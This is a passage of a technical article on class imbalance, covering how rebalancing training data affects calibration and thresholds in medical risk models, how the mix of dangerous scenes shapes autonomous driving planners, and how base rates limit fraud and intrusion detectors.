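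Rebalancing seems to have overcorrected in a 2024 project that Intharah and colleagues cite in their survey of SMOTE. Researchers built 1,566 models from four large health databases and also tested them on patients from other databases. Rebalancing generally did not improve the AUROC, and it led the models to overestimate risk. Correcting for the changed class mix fixed most of the overestimation, but random forests trained on duplicated patients then tended to underestimate risk.

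Andersen and colleagues tested only even mixes, but the project also included milder ones, with up to 20 ordinary patients for each patient with the outcome. These distorted the probabilities less, as the odds formula implies, but did not generally improve the ranking either.

### Lowering the threshold instead

Many developers rebalance because a model trained on the natural mix seems to miss nearly every case. In a typical example, *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* used a diabetes registry to predict which patients would need a lot of hospital care in the following year. Models trained without oversampling had about the same AUROC as those trained on duplicated patients, and a larger share of the patients they flagged were true cases. But they classified almost every patient as a non-case, so the researchers judged them not useful and dropped them.

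When a well-calibrated risk model raises too few alarms, the remedy is to lower the alarm threshold, which doesn't require retraining. Rebalancing the training data instead mistakes a problem with the threshold for a problem with the model. If 5% of patients have an outcome, a well-calibrated model will seldom give anyone a risk above 50%, so a program that raises an alarm only above 50% will seldom raise one. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations with a 1% outcome, the median sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 was zero.

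In the ovarian tumour study, lowering the threshold had the same effect on the alarms as rebalancing. At a threshold of 0.5, the models trained on the natural mix had a sensitivity of about 30% and a *specificity* of 96%, meaning that they correctly raised no alarm for 96% of the women with benign tumours. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues then lowered the threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training set, and compared the results with those of the rebalanced models at 0.5. Across all the models, sensitivity was between 69% and 75% and specificity between 74% and 78%. The results match because, by the odds formula, a score of 0.5 from a model trained on an even mix means a true risk equal to the base rate.

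A hospital with few specialist surgeons may want to refer only women with a risk above 30%, while one with spare capacity may prefer 10%. Each can use its own threshold with a calibrated model, but a hospital that refers women who score above 30% on the rebalanced ovarian model would be referring those with a risk above about 9%.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the harm with *net benefit*, which subtracts false alarms from correct ones after weighting the false alarms by the threshold $t$:

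$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{\text{false positives}}{N}$$

The weight is 1 at a threshold of 50%, because someone who operates only when the risk exceeds 50% considers an unnecessary operation as bad as a missed cancer. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 women have a malignant tumour. With the error rates above, the natural-mix model at 50% would find about 60 cancers and raise 32 false alarms, a net benefit of 0.028. A rebalanced model would find about 144 cancers but raise 192 false alarms, a net benefit of −0.048. Operating on nobody would have a net benefit of zero, which is better than following the rebalanced model.

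In the actual test data, the rebalanced models had a negative net benefit at every threshold from 30% upwards. A sensitivity of 30% can be the right result for a doctor who wants to act only when the predicted risk is above 50%. A doctor who finds that sensitivity unacceptable has a lower threshold in mind and should use that threshold instead.

Several other comparisons favour moving the threshold. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* (2024) finds that an alternative that avoids resampling ranked patients as well as resampled models did and generally gave better-calibrated probabilities. Intharah and colleagues tested six algorithms on 106 datasets, or 636 combinations. They scored each with the *G-mean*, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, which is highest when both are fairly high. SMOTE improved the G-mean at the standard threshold in 83.5% of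 the combinations, but it improved the AUROC in only 49.7%, about what chance would produce, and worsened the Brier score in 73.9%. With a random forest or gradient boosting (which includes XGBoost), tuning the threshold without resampling also beat SMOTE on the G-mean, by a median of about 0.04.

Intharah and colleagues also show why the literature on SMOTE gives a different impression. They examined 71 studies, most of which propose new ways of rebalancing, and none reported any measure of calibration. The most popular measure was the G-mean, which improves when rebalancing changes the alarms but doesn't measure how it changes the probabilities. Only three of the studies compared the new method with moving the threshold, and only one compared it with ordinary class weights.

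Intharah and colleagues read 110 papers that applied SMOTE or a similar method to a real problem, many of them medical, and found that only two assessed calibration. In 46 papers, researchers oversampled the whole dataset before setting aside test cases, which puts artificial copies of the test patients into the training set and inflates the results. The survey describes more than 20 studies of preterm birth whose near-perfect scores collapsed when other researchers split the data before oversampling. Intharah and colleagues also looked for a study that measured whether SMOTE improved decisions in practice, and found none.

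### When rebalancing can help

The best evidence for rebalancing concerns weaker algorithms. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark in which Kovács tested 85 ways of oversampling on 104 datasets. With plain SMOTE, the average AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.881 for a decision tree and from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine. A change in the classification threshold cannot explain these gains, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

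Carriero and colleagues saw something similar in their 2% scenario, where the training set had about 1,800 patients, only about 36 of whom had the outcome. Undersampling raised the AUROC of the support vector machine from 0.71 to 0.84 and that of the random forest from 0.78 to 0.82, and it improved both models' calibration slopes. But logistic regression already reached 0.84 without rebalancing, and XGBoost got worse with every kind of rebalancing. A developer with such data could get the same improvement by switching to logistic regression. The simulated data were simple enough to suit logistic regression, though, and on more complicated data there may be no easy substitute for rebalancing.

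The benefit seems to disappear as algorithms improve. Kovács did not test strong ensembles of trees. Intharah and colleagues report that later comparisons included them and found that balancing helped weak algorithms but not strong ones. They also tried SMOTE with TabPFN-3.5, a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. SMOTE lowered its AUROC by a median of 0.017 and worsened its Brier score.

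Having very few patients with the outcome is a weaker reason to rebalance than it appears. Undersampling does the most harm in these cases because it reduces the whole dataset to the size of the rare class. On Liu's most imbalanced dataset, which had 70 common cases for each rare one, undersampling raised the expected calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Oversampling keeps all the data but adds no new patients. One study in the survey got promising results from a modified version of SMOTE after its researchers had made the outcome artificially rarer. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did not test outcomes below 1%, so it is still unclear whether rebalancing helps with very rare diseases.

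Undersampling makes more sense when there is too much data. Andersen and colleagues found one clear improvement in ranking, on a dataset of 3.7 million blood-sugar measurements from intensive care, 1.85% of which were dangerously low. An even mix of low and ordinary readings keeps less than 4% of such a dataset but still contains tens of thousands of low readings. A random forest trained this way had an AUROC of 0.91 instead of 0.88. Andersen and colleagues suggest that the ordinary readings had dominated how the trees split the data.

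However, that model's Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118, and its precision, averaged over all levels of sensitivity, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. For a ward that can respond to only a few alarms, average precision matters more than AUROC, which can improve through better ranking of patients whom no doctor would have looked at anyway. A developer without the computing time to train on every record may still have good reason to discard common cases and correct the probabilities afterwards.

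Images are the most important exception. A neural network for X-rays has to learn which patterns matter, and it trains on small batches that may contain no rare cases. A logistic regression or a boosted ensemble of trees usually uses the whole table at every step, and its inputs, such as age or blood pressure, are already meaningful. The slow learning that Bachoc and colleagues measured on photographs is therefore much less of a concern for a logistic regression with a few predictors.

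Even for images, rebalancing the data from the start may not be the best choice. Kang and colleagues (2020), as described by Intharah and colleagues, trained image networks on the natural mix, then used balanced data to retrain only the last stage, which turns the learned features into a decision. This worked better than balancing the data throughout, which suggests that the networks learned features at least as well from the natural mix. The probabilities still needed checking, since other researchers found that networks trained on uneven data were overconfident even after this kind of two-stage training.

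### A rule for deciding

Developers of a medical model that works from a table of measurements should train it on the natural mix by default. They should try both a plain logistic regression and a strong ensemble of trees, check the calibration of each, and set the threshold according to how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Andersen and colleagues give much the same advice.

Rebalancing is worth trying if a model trained on the natural mix of patients still ranks them poorly, or if the dataset is too large to use in full. The developer should choose the measure of success in advance and compare the rebalanced model with the best natural-mix model, not just with the same algorithm at a threshold of 0.5. The comparison must use patients in their natural proportions who were not used in training or resampling. If the rebalanced model ranks them clearly better, it is worth keeping,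 but it needs recalibration before anyone reads its scores as risks. A clinic that only uses the scores to call the 50 highest-ranked patients can skip recalibration.

This rule extends only partly to other kinds of data. The overestimated probabilities should appear wherever a model fully learns a changed mix, because they follow from Bayes' rule. But the finding that rebalancing does not improve the ranking is empirical and comes mostly from tables with at most a few dozen columns and outcomes that affect at least 1% of patients. A driving system must recognise hazards in camera images, and some of those hazards occur in fewer than one scene in a million. None of these medical experiments tested anything close to that, so such a system may still need many more dangerous examples than it would meet on the road.

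## Choosing how many dangerous scenes to train a driving system on

A medical risk model produces a probability, and a clinic can correct that probability or move the decision threshold without changing the model. Many learned driving systems instead produce an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration, or a path for the next few seconds. If the training mix has biased such a system toward caution, there may be no probability to correct, and the car will drive more slowly or brake more often than it should.

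Danger on the road is also a matter of degree, whereas a tumour is either malignant or benign. A busy junction is more dangerous than an empty street but less dangerous than a junction where someone is running a red light. Nobody has labelled every recorded scene as dangerous or safe, so the developer has no classes to balance and no base rate to put into the odds formula. They first need a way to measure how dangerous a scene is.

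### Waymo's difficulty scores

In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) built such a measure at Waymo. They cut more than 14,000 hours of driving into over 5 million ten-second segments. Most of the driving was uneventful. In about half of a random sample, Waymo's car was the only road user moving, and in another quarter the other road users may not have been close enough to affect it.

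To find the difficult segments, they trained a *difficulty model* on data that Waymo already had. Engineers there routinely replay recorded segments in a simulator with an experimental planner (the software that chooses the car's path) in control, and examine the failures. The difficulty model learned to predict whether the planner would cause a collision or a near miss. Its only input was the recorded segment, drawn as two overhead images, one showing the path of Waymo's car and the other showing the road and everyone else on it. The failures came from several planners in different areas, so the model's score should depend more on the scene than on any one planner's weaknesses.

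Bronstein and colleagues trained their model on 5,600 collisions or near misses and 80,000 segments without one, after cutting the number of uneventful segments by several orders of magnitude. They deliberately left the model's scores uncalibrated because the true failure rate was so low that calibrating to it would have been numerically unstable. The scores therefore overstate the risk. By the odds formula, a score of 0.85 would mean a risk of about 5% if they kept 1 uneventful segment in 100, and about 0.6% if they kept 1 in 1,000. Only around 0.5% of all segments scored above 0.85.

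Even the corrected scores would probably be wrong. The average score across the driving data was about 0.16. Failures made up only 6.5% of the difficulty model's training set, so a model well calibrated on that set should average less than 0.065 on ordinary driving. Thinning can't explain the gap, so the scores must also have been too high for some other reason.

An uncalibrated score can still rank segments. Bronstein and colleagues sorted theirs into ten equal buckets by difficulty and tried three ways of sampling from them. One planner saw only the hardest bucket. For another, the *uniform* schedule drew from each bucket in proportion to the range of scores it covered. The *gradual* schedule started with the natural mix and moved towards weights proportional to each bucket's average score. The weights they published imply the following mixes:

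| Sampling | Scenes from the hardest tenth | Scenes from the easiest half |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 10% | 50% |
| Hardest tenth only | 100% | 0% |
| Uniform | 57% | 10% |
| Gradual, halfway through training | 26% | 26% |
| Gradual, at the end | 34% | 15% |

The uniform and gradual schedules use the size of the scores as well as their order, so dropping some of the uneventful segments also affected which scenes the planners trained on. Correcting the scores with the odds formula first would have made the uniform schedule draw about 95% of its scenes from the hardest tenth instead of 57%.

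### What the harder mixes did to ordinary driving

The planners learned by *imitation*, meaning training rewarded them for driving like the recorded car. Bronstein and colleagues trained ten copies on each mix and tested them in simulation on 20,000 randomly chosen segments, so the test covered ordinary driving in its natural proportions. *Route progress* is the distance the planner covered along the route divided by the distance the recorded car covered.

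| Training scenes | Collision | Left the road | Left the route | Any of these failures | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 1.46% | 0.73% | 1.38% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 0.67% | 1.34% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth only | 4.15% | 0.98% | 1.14% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth only | 1.23% | 0.74% | 1.33% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Uniform | 1.17% | 0.75% | 1.35% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
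| Gradual | 1.25% | 0.74% | 1.19% | 2.92% | 80.5% |
| Hardest and easiest tenths | 1.28% | 0.65% | 1.18% | 2.94% | 80.0% |
| Hardest 1% only | 1.39% | 0.99% | 1.53% | 3.66% | 79.4% |

Ten times as much natural data made no real difference. The three schedules, each using a tenth of the data, cut the collision rate from 1.50% to between 1.17% and 1.25%. Training only on the hardest tenth also lowered route progress by about three percentage points, but the ten copies varied enough that the true drop could be much smaller or larger.

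The planners' relative performance depended on scene difficulty, which the averages don't show. On the hardest scenes, the uniform planner and the one trained only on the hardest tenth had far fewer collisions than a planner trained on a random tenth. On easy scenes they were no better and sometimes worse, particularly at staying on the road and following the route, because easy scenes had become too rare in their training.

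This is why the gradual schedule had the lowest overall failure rate of the three. Its planner collided slightly more often than the uniform one (1.25% against 1.17%) but left the route less often (1.19% against 1.35%), and the overall rate counts every kind of failure equally. Ordinary driving consists mostly of easy scenes, so a small improvement on them can outweigh a larger one on the few hard scenes. The planner trained on both the hardest and the easiest tenth did almost as well. This supports the idea that the hardest-only planner was missing easy examples, though the combined planner also had twice as much data. The gradual schedule's lead over the uniform one is only 0.15 percentage points, less than the uncertainty in the difference, so another experiment could easily reverse their order. Bronstein and colleagues also tried reweighting the loss to undo the oversampling, which a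 later section covers.

A planner can get worse on easy scenes for two reasons. It may have *lost competence* because it has seen too few ordinary bends and junctions to handle them properly, or it may have an *inflated expectation of danger*, meaning that it can handle the scene but acts as if a hazard were more likely than it is. Either problem can lower route progress. A car that drives off an empty road has lost competence, while one that crawls past every parked van probably expects too much danger.

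Bronstein and colleagues mostly measured competence and did not measure comfort or braking, but one of their extra tests hints that the uniform planner was more cautious. In the main test, the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not react. The extra test repeated the main test with reacting vehicles, in scenes with at least eight of them. The uniform planner then covered only 75.5% of the recorded distance, against 84.6% for the random-tenth planner, but it collided less (1.16% against 1.47%) and left the road less than half as often. Bronstein and colleagues did not know why progress rose for one planner and fell for the other, and such crowded scenes are not ordinary driving.

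### Why learning from penalties is riskier

Training a planner to imitate recorded drivers gives it some protection against expecting danger too often. Suppose a hedge hides a side road, and a car pulls out of that road in 1 of every 10,000 passes. The recorded driver can't see the car until it appears, so they approach the hedge the same way whether or not a car is coming. Repeating the recordings in which a car pulls out therefore doesn't teach the planner to approach hedges more slowly.

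The protection weakens if the selection depends on what the driver did. Waymo's difficulty model takes the recorded car's path as input, so it may favour segments in which the driver braked or swerved. A planner trained on those segments would also brake or swerve more often.

*Reinforcement learning*, in which the planner tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties, offers no such protection. Suppose the penalty is 5,000 for a collision at the hedge and 1 for slowing down. At the natural rate of 1 collision in 10,000 passes, the average penalty for keeping speed is 0.5, so the planner learns to keep its speed. If a car pulls out in 1 of every 500 training passes, that average rises to 10, and the planner learns to slow down at every such hedge.

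Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two kinds of learning. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and the difficulty model described above. Their planner imitated the recordings and also received a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the edge of the road. They tested ordinary driving as well as hard scenes. The table gives route progress on ordinary driving:

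| Training scenes | Imitation only | Imitation and reinforcement | Reinforcement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.0% | 95.3% | 77.8% |
| Hardest 10% | 98.1% | 87.6% | 71.1% |
| Hardest 1% | 94.1% | 75.0% | 75.6% |

Training on the hardest 10% of scenes instead of all of them reduced the share of ordinary segments in which the combined planner collided or left the road from 3.35% to 2.81%. But its progress fell by nearly eight percentage points, compared with about one for the imitation-only planner. With the hardest 1%, the combined planner's failure rate rose back to 3.38%, and it covered only three quarters of the recorded distance.

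We would expect this pattern from the hedge example, but the penalties could also explain it. They didn't reward the planner for making progress, and the planner that learned from reinforcement alone covered only 78% of the distance even on the natural mix. Lu and colleagues found that adding a small reward for progress made the combined planner drive considerably farther with little loss of safety. The reward was therefore at least partly responsible for the slow driving, and a harder mix may have made the problem worse. The figures are rough because each comes from three training runs, and the runs behind the 95.3% and the 75.0% differed widely.

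Slow driving wasn't always safe either. In one simulated scene, the planner trained only by reinforcement learning slowed down in an intersection, and another car hit it from behind. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of the combined planner and 40 of an imitation planner, all in hard scenes. In 15 of the combined planner's failures and 6 of the imitation planner's, another vehicle hit the planner's car after it had left the recorded path. The simulator exaggerates this problem because vehicles that replay a recording can't brake in response to the planner.

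### Adding crash scenes to ordinary data

Recordings of real traffic contain very few crashes, so Wang, Lan and colleagues generated crash scenes for *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025). A language model turned written descriptions of crashes into rough layouts, and a traffic generator added the vehicles' movements. The researchers kept a scene only if the vehicles followed their lanes, a crash occurred, and the car controlled by the planner had at least one path that would have avoided it, which left 1,902 of the 53,510 generated scenes.

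A crash scene contains no good driving to imitate. Their planner instead chose from a fixed set of paths, and learned to predict how a simulator would score each one for safety, progress and comfort. They then trained it further on a random sequence of ordinary and crash batches, and varied the ratio between them:

| Ordinary batches per crash batch | Overall score, crash scenes | Overall score, ordinary scenes | Progress, ordinary scenes | Avoiding at-fault collisions, ordinary scenes |
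|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crash batches | 0.336 | 0.833 | 0.754 | 0.982 |
| 15 | 0.404 | 0.835 | 0.756 | 0.980 |
| 10 | 0.415 | 0.832 | 0.755 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 0.411 | 0.802 | 0.711 | 0.967 |

When ordinary scenes outnumbered crash scenes by 15 or 10 to 1, the planner got better at crash scenes and no measurably worse at ordinary ones. At 5 to 1, where about 17% of batches were crashes, it got worse at ordinary driving and no better overall at crash scenes. It made less progress and caused more collisions. Extra caution could explain the reduced progress but is unlikely to explain the extra collisions, so at least part of the decline was a loss of driving skill.

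Wang and colleagues report a 56% improvement on crash scenes over a planner that also imitated recorded driving. Against the same design without imitation, the improvement is about 24%. Their test of ordinary driving was also harder than ordinary driving is, because its 136 samples came from a dataset that concentrates on moments when the car changes what it is doing and leaves out those when it could carry on as before. The test therefore largely lacked the easiest scenes, where the planner Waymo trained only on the hardest scenes did badly.

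### Training against an attacker

In *adversarial training*, a second program controls another vehicle in the simulator in ways meant to make the planner fail. A common version is closed-loop adversarial training (CAT), introduced in 2023. CAT takes a recorded scene, predicts several paths that a nearby vehicle might follow, and picks one that is plausible and likely to cause a collision.

In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue that such attacks can make a planner over-cautious. If an attack leaves the planner no way to escape, every action earns the same large penalty, so the planner can't learn which action was better. It may settle into timid driving, or training may collapse. Mei and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feng and colleagues on dense learning as evidence that this harms normal driving.

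To fix this, they first adjusted the attacker to prefer attacks that a rule-based driver could survive if it knew exactly how the other vehicles would move. They also trained a separate model to predict the current planner's chance of failing in each scene, and sampled scenes in proportion to that chance. This is a *curriculum*, a training mix that changes as the planner improves. The chance that a training run includes a new attack rises from zero at the start to 90% by the halfway point.

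Their own results don't show the collapse, however. In unmodified recorded traffic, a planner trained with plain CAT completed slightly more of its routes than one trained without attacks. Three other papers from 2026 allow the same comparison: Kim and Choi's *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*; Ye, Zhang and colleagues' *Lamarck's Driving School*; and *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*. Each cell below gives route completion and then collision rate in unmodified recorded traffic. The papers define completion differently, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

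| Paper | Trained on recorded traffic only | Trained with CAT | Trained with the paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | 74%, 19% | 76%, 16% | 79%, 12% |
| Kim and Choi | 68%, 17% | 67%, 18% | 73%, 15% |
| Ye and colleagues | 80%, 18% | 82%, 16% | 85%, 13% |
| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* | 69%, 21% | 72%, 18% | 74%, 16% |

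CAT raised route completion by two or three percentage points in three of the four papers and lowered it by one point in the fourth. Attacks alone evidently don't make a planner too cautious to finish its route. One likely reason is that planners in this kind of experiment, unlike Lu and colleagues' planner, usually earn a reward for completing the route. Another is that few attacks were unsurvivable to begin with. The rule-based driver could survive 96% of the attacks proposed by Mei and colleagues' attacker before they adjusted it, and 99.9% afterwards. The share of unsurvivable attacks in training may have been higher than 4%, because CAT selects the more dangerous proposals.

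The best evidence of over-cautious driving comes from *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), which reports average speed in ordinary traffic. The planner trained with CAT drove 22% more slowly than one trained with the paper's own adjustable attacker. It also completed less of its routes (67% against 77%) and was no safer, with about as many collisions. The comparison is between two attackers, so it does not establish that either planner drove more slowly than it would have without attacks.

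The strength of the attacks matters as well. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization*, the attacker generates several possible paths for another vehicle, estimates the total reward $R_k$ that the planner would earn against path $k$, and picks a path with probability

$$P(k) \propto e^{-R_k/\tau}$$

The attacker always picks the path that is worst for the planner when τ is close to zero, and picks almost at random when τ is large. The planner did best with a moderate value of 0.1. It did worse with values near zero, probably because the attacker overwhelmed it early in training, and worse with a value of 5 because the attacks were too weak.

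This attacker is also designed to reduce the planner's whole reward, not just to cause a crash, and some of its attacks make the planner stall at a junction. Stalling lowers the planner's reward, which should discourage excessive caution but may not eliminate it. After two existing planners were retrained with the same method, their crash rates fell by 26% and 23%, but they became somewhat less efficient.

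Training on unrealistic attacks can make a planner worse than training on none. Kim and Choi compared their method with Adv-BMT, which places a new vehicle in contact with the planner's car at a random position and then works backwards to generate a path to that point. The added vehicle crossed the edge of the road in 62% of Adv-BMT's scenes, against 10% with their own method. In ordinary traffic, planners trained on Adv-BMT's scenes had more collisions than planners trained on recorded traffic alone (20% against 17%) and left the road more often (29% against 24%). They also collided in more of the dangerous scenes (38% against 32%). These planners seem to have become less competent, since an over-cautious planner would not leave the road more often.

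### Searching for the best mix

All these methods assume that someone knows which scenes to add, whether the hardest ones, the crashes or the current planner's weak spots. Ye and colleagues instead compared training mixes to find which worked best. They started with 400 recorded scenes and added 1,510 varied and 658 dangerous versions of them. In each of 12 rounds, they trained ten planners for 25,000 steps, each on a different mix, and scored them on separate scenes. They carried the best planners and their mixes into the next round, combining or slightly altering some of the mixes.

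Ye and colleagues averaged the winning mixes into a fixed programme of six stages, which did not simply become more dangerous. It started with dense traffic and short following distances, then moved to smooth driving, then fast and crowded traffic, then nearly empty roads with complicated edges. The last 50,000 of the 300,000 training steps used slow or calm traffic with plenty of space between vehicles. The other of the two best schedules, Waymo's gradual one, ends with its hardest mix.

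In ordinary Waymo traffic, the six-stage programme reduced collisions to 13%, from 18% with training on plain recorded traffic. On the nuScenes dataset, collisions hardly changed (21.9% against 22.2%), but the planner left the road less often. Ye and colleagues did not split these results by difficulty, so the averages could hide a loss on the easiest scenes. Changing the mix without a good guide can evidently do harm, since a single run with random mixes at each stage scored 71.8 overall, compared with an average of 78.6 for plain recorded traffic.

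Training on dangerous scenes may not always make a planner cautious. In one example, Ye and colleagues trained copies of one starting planner on different mixes of scenes. The copy trained in dense traffic with small safety margins tried to squeeze through a narrow gap and collided, while the copy trained in calm traffic slowed down earlier and got through. The researchers warn that such cases don't prove what caused the difference, but a planner may well learn from crowded scenes that small gaps are normal.

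These experiments do not establish a single best percentage. Waymo's gradual schedule ended with 34% of its scenes from the hardest tenth, while Wang and colleagues' planner got worse when crashes made up 17% of its batches. The two figures measure different things, because nothing goes wrong in most scenes, even in the hardest tenth of ordinary driving. Developers have to find the limit for their own system. They can raise the share of hard scenes in steps, keep some easy scenes throughout, and test each version on natural driving scenes grouped by difficulty. If results on the easy scenes start to get worse, the share of hard scenes is too high.

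### Needless braking on real roads

All of these results come from simulators. None of the studies examines regulators' files or drivers' complaints about needless braking. None traces needless braking by a real car to the mix of scenes its driving system was trained on, so that link remains a plausible hypothesis.

A complaint that a car braked for nothing cannot show that the training mix was responsible, because the sensors may have registered a shadow as an obstacle or an engineer may have set the braking threshold too low. To show that it was, the developer would have to retrain the same system with fewer dangerous scenes, leave the sensors, rewards and thresholds unchanged, and compare how often the two versions brake needlessly over the same miles, with dangers occurring at their natural rate.

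Most of these studies report route completion and collision rates, which are poor measures of whether a planner overestimates danger. A car that brakes at every hedge can still finish its route without a collision. Average speed and route progress are better measures, but a planner may also be slow because it handles the road poorly. If the planner forecasts what other road users will do, the developer can check directly whether cars pull out of hidden side roads as often as it predicts. Otherwise, the developer can collect a few thousand scenes in which a hazard was possible but did not appear, and compare how often the planner and human drivers brake in them. None of the studies reports either test.

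## Training and setting alarms for fraud, intrusions and other anomalies

Fraud detectors, intrusion detectors and spam filters score a stream of events, and people investigate the events with the highest scores. Attacks can be far rarer than the medical outcomes discussed earlier, so even if a detector does very well on a balanced test set, in use almost all of its alarms can be false.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of normal events. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and normal events, 99% of its alarms are real. If 1 event in 10,000 is an attack, a million events contain 100 attacks. The detector catches 99 of them but also flags 9,999 normal events, so about 1% of its alarms are real.

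### How few false alarms an intrusion detector can afford

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the same numbers for a medical test. The *base-rate fallacy* is people's tendency to ignore how rare something is when they judge what a positive result means. Axelsson then worked through the case of a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. Such a network might write a million log records a day and suffer two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. If the detector judges records in groups of ten, it sees 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions. Bayes' rule then gives the precision:

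| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision if it catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

Raising sensitivity hardly improves precision here. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, going from 70% to 100% sensitivity raises precision from 1.4% to 2%. Keeping sensitivity at 70% and cutting the false positive rate tenfold raises precision from 1.4% to 12%. Axelsson concluded that how well an intrusion detector suppresses false alarms limits what it can do, and that this network needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000.

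That requirement depends on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Axelsson assumed that a security officer would stop trusting the detector if about half its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he based the assumption on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. Among the detectors with published results at the time, those that looked for unusual behaviour had false positive rates at least ten times too high. A few others came close to meeting the requirement.

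The target also depends on what counts as one event. If the detector classified records in groups of 100, there would be only 10,000 events a day, and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would keep false alarms to one a day. Axelsson acknowledged that the choice of unit was an open problem and the assumed frequencies were subjective. False alarms per day are easier to compare between detectors than false positive rates.

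If the detector was trained on equal numbers of intrusions and normal events, the odds formula implies that an event on this network with a score of 0.99998 has only a 50% chance of being an intrusion.

### What discarding normal payments does to the ranking

The formula can correct a model's probabilities, but it can't restore what the model failed to learn because the developer discarded data. Dal Pozzolo (2015) examined both effects in *Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a doctoral thesis written with the payments company Worldline. On several real datasets, including one of card payments, the thesis shows that the correction and a matching threshold repair the probabilities and the decisions based on them. The correction doesn't change how the undersampled model ranks cases.

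Whether that ranking is better or worse than the original depends on two opposing effects. Take two payments whose true risks differ by a small amount Δp, and suppose that a model's estimates contain normally distributed noise with variance ν. The chance that the model ranks the two payments in the wrong order is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta p}{\sqrt{2\nu}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Undersampling changes the gap between the two risks, because it changes the risks themselves. It also increases the noise, to a variance $\nu_s$, because the model has less data. If the developer keeps a fraction β of the normal payments, a small gap grows or shrinks by the factor on the left below, and undersampling improves the ranking when

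$$\frac{\beta}{\left(p+\beta(1-p)\right)^2} > \sqrt{\frac{\nu_s}{\nu}}$$

For example, if the gap equals the standard deviation of the noise, the model gets the order wrong 24% of the time. If undersampling doubles the noise, that error rate falls to 14% when it also triples the gap, but rises to 43% when it halves the gap.

Undersampling widens the gap between two payments' scores when their risk is low and narrows it when their risk is high. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and the developer undersamples to an even mix, the gap widens only where the true risk is below about 3%. Undersampling may therefore help to rank payments that nobody will check while making the order less reliable at the top of the investigators' list. The wider gap helps only because a newly trained model has its own noise. Stretching a finished model's scores in the same way would stretch the noise too and leave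 the ranking unchanged.

Dal Pozzolo tested the condition on artificial data with known risks, using 1,000 training sets for each task. In the first task, 5% of cases were positive. After undersampling to an even mix, the condition held for 89% of the test cases, and the rank correlation between estimated and true risks in that group rose from 0.30 to 0.75. It also rose among the other cases, from 0.75 to 0.78, so undersampling did not always do harm where the condition failed. In the second task, with 25% positive cases, the correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.79 where the condition held and fell from 0.90 to 0.87 where it did not.

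On real datasets, the share of cases that met the condition ranged from less than half to more than 80%. The condition is hard to check because it depends on the true risk, which the developer is trying to estimate. Dal Pozzolo had to approximate the true risk with a random forest. The thesis treats the result mainly as a warning against undersampling to an even mix by default, and recommends comparing several mixes on the data at hand.

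Undersampling, which discards training data, seems to be a mistake when a bank weighs the expected cost of each payment. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection by using Calibrated Probabilities* (2014) compared models by the money they saved. When the models' probabilities determined the decisions, training on the full dataset gave significantly better results than undersampling.

### Learning from known attacks

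Rebalancing requires examples of the rare class, but attackers can invent attacks that no example covers. Some detectors avoid this problem by training only on normal data and flagging whatever looks unusual. They can catch new kinds of attack, but they also flag unusual activity that is harmless, and Axelsson notes that an attacker can gradually teach them to accept bad behaviour as normal. Other detectors learn from both normal data and known attacks, or look for patterns that an expert has written down. These usually handle familiar attacks better, but known attacks may not be representative of unknown ones.

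A detector can badly misjudge an unfamiliar attack. In an invented example, a million payments include 1,000 frauds, half from an old scheme and half from a new one. The only frauds in the training data come from the old scheme. The last column shows the risk that a perfect learner would report after the developer corrects for the training mix.

| Type of payment | Legitimate | Old scheme | New scheme | True risk | Reported risk |
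|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large purchase abroad | 9,000 | 500 | 0 | 5.3% | 10% |
| Burst of small payments | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 33% | 0% |
| Anything else | 989,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The detector overstates the risk of large purchases abroad, because the correction attributes all 1,000 frauds to the old scheme. It also gives bursts of small payments, the most dangerous kind, a risk of zero. Repeating the old frauds until they make up half the training set raises the uncorrected score for a large purchase abroad to 99%, but the bursts still score zero. A detector trained only on legitimate payments would flag the bursts first, since they are the rarest type. It would flag 1,000 harmless payments of another unusual kind, such as donations after an earthquake, just as readily.

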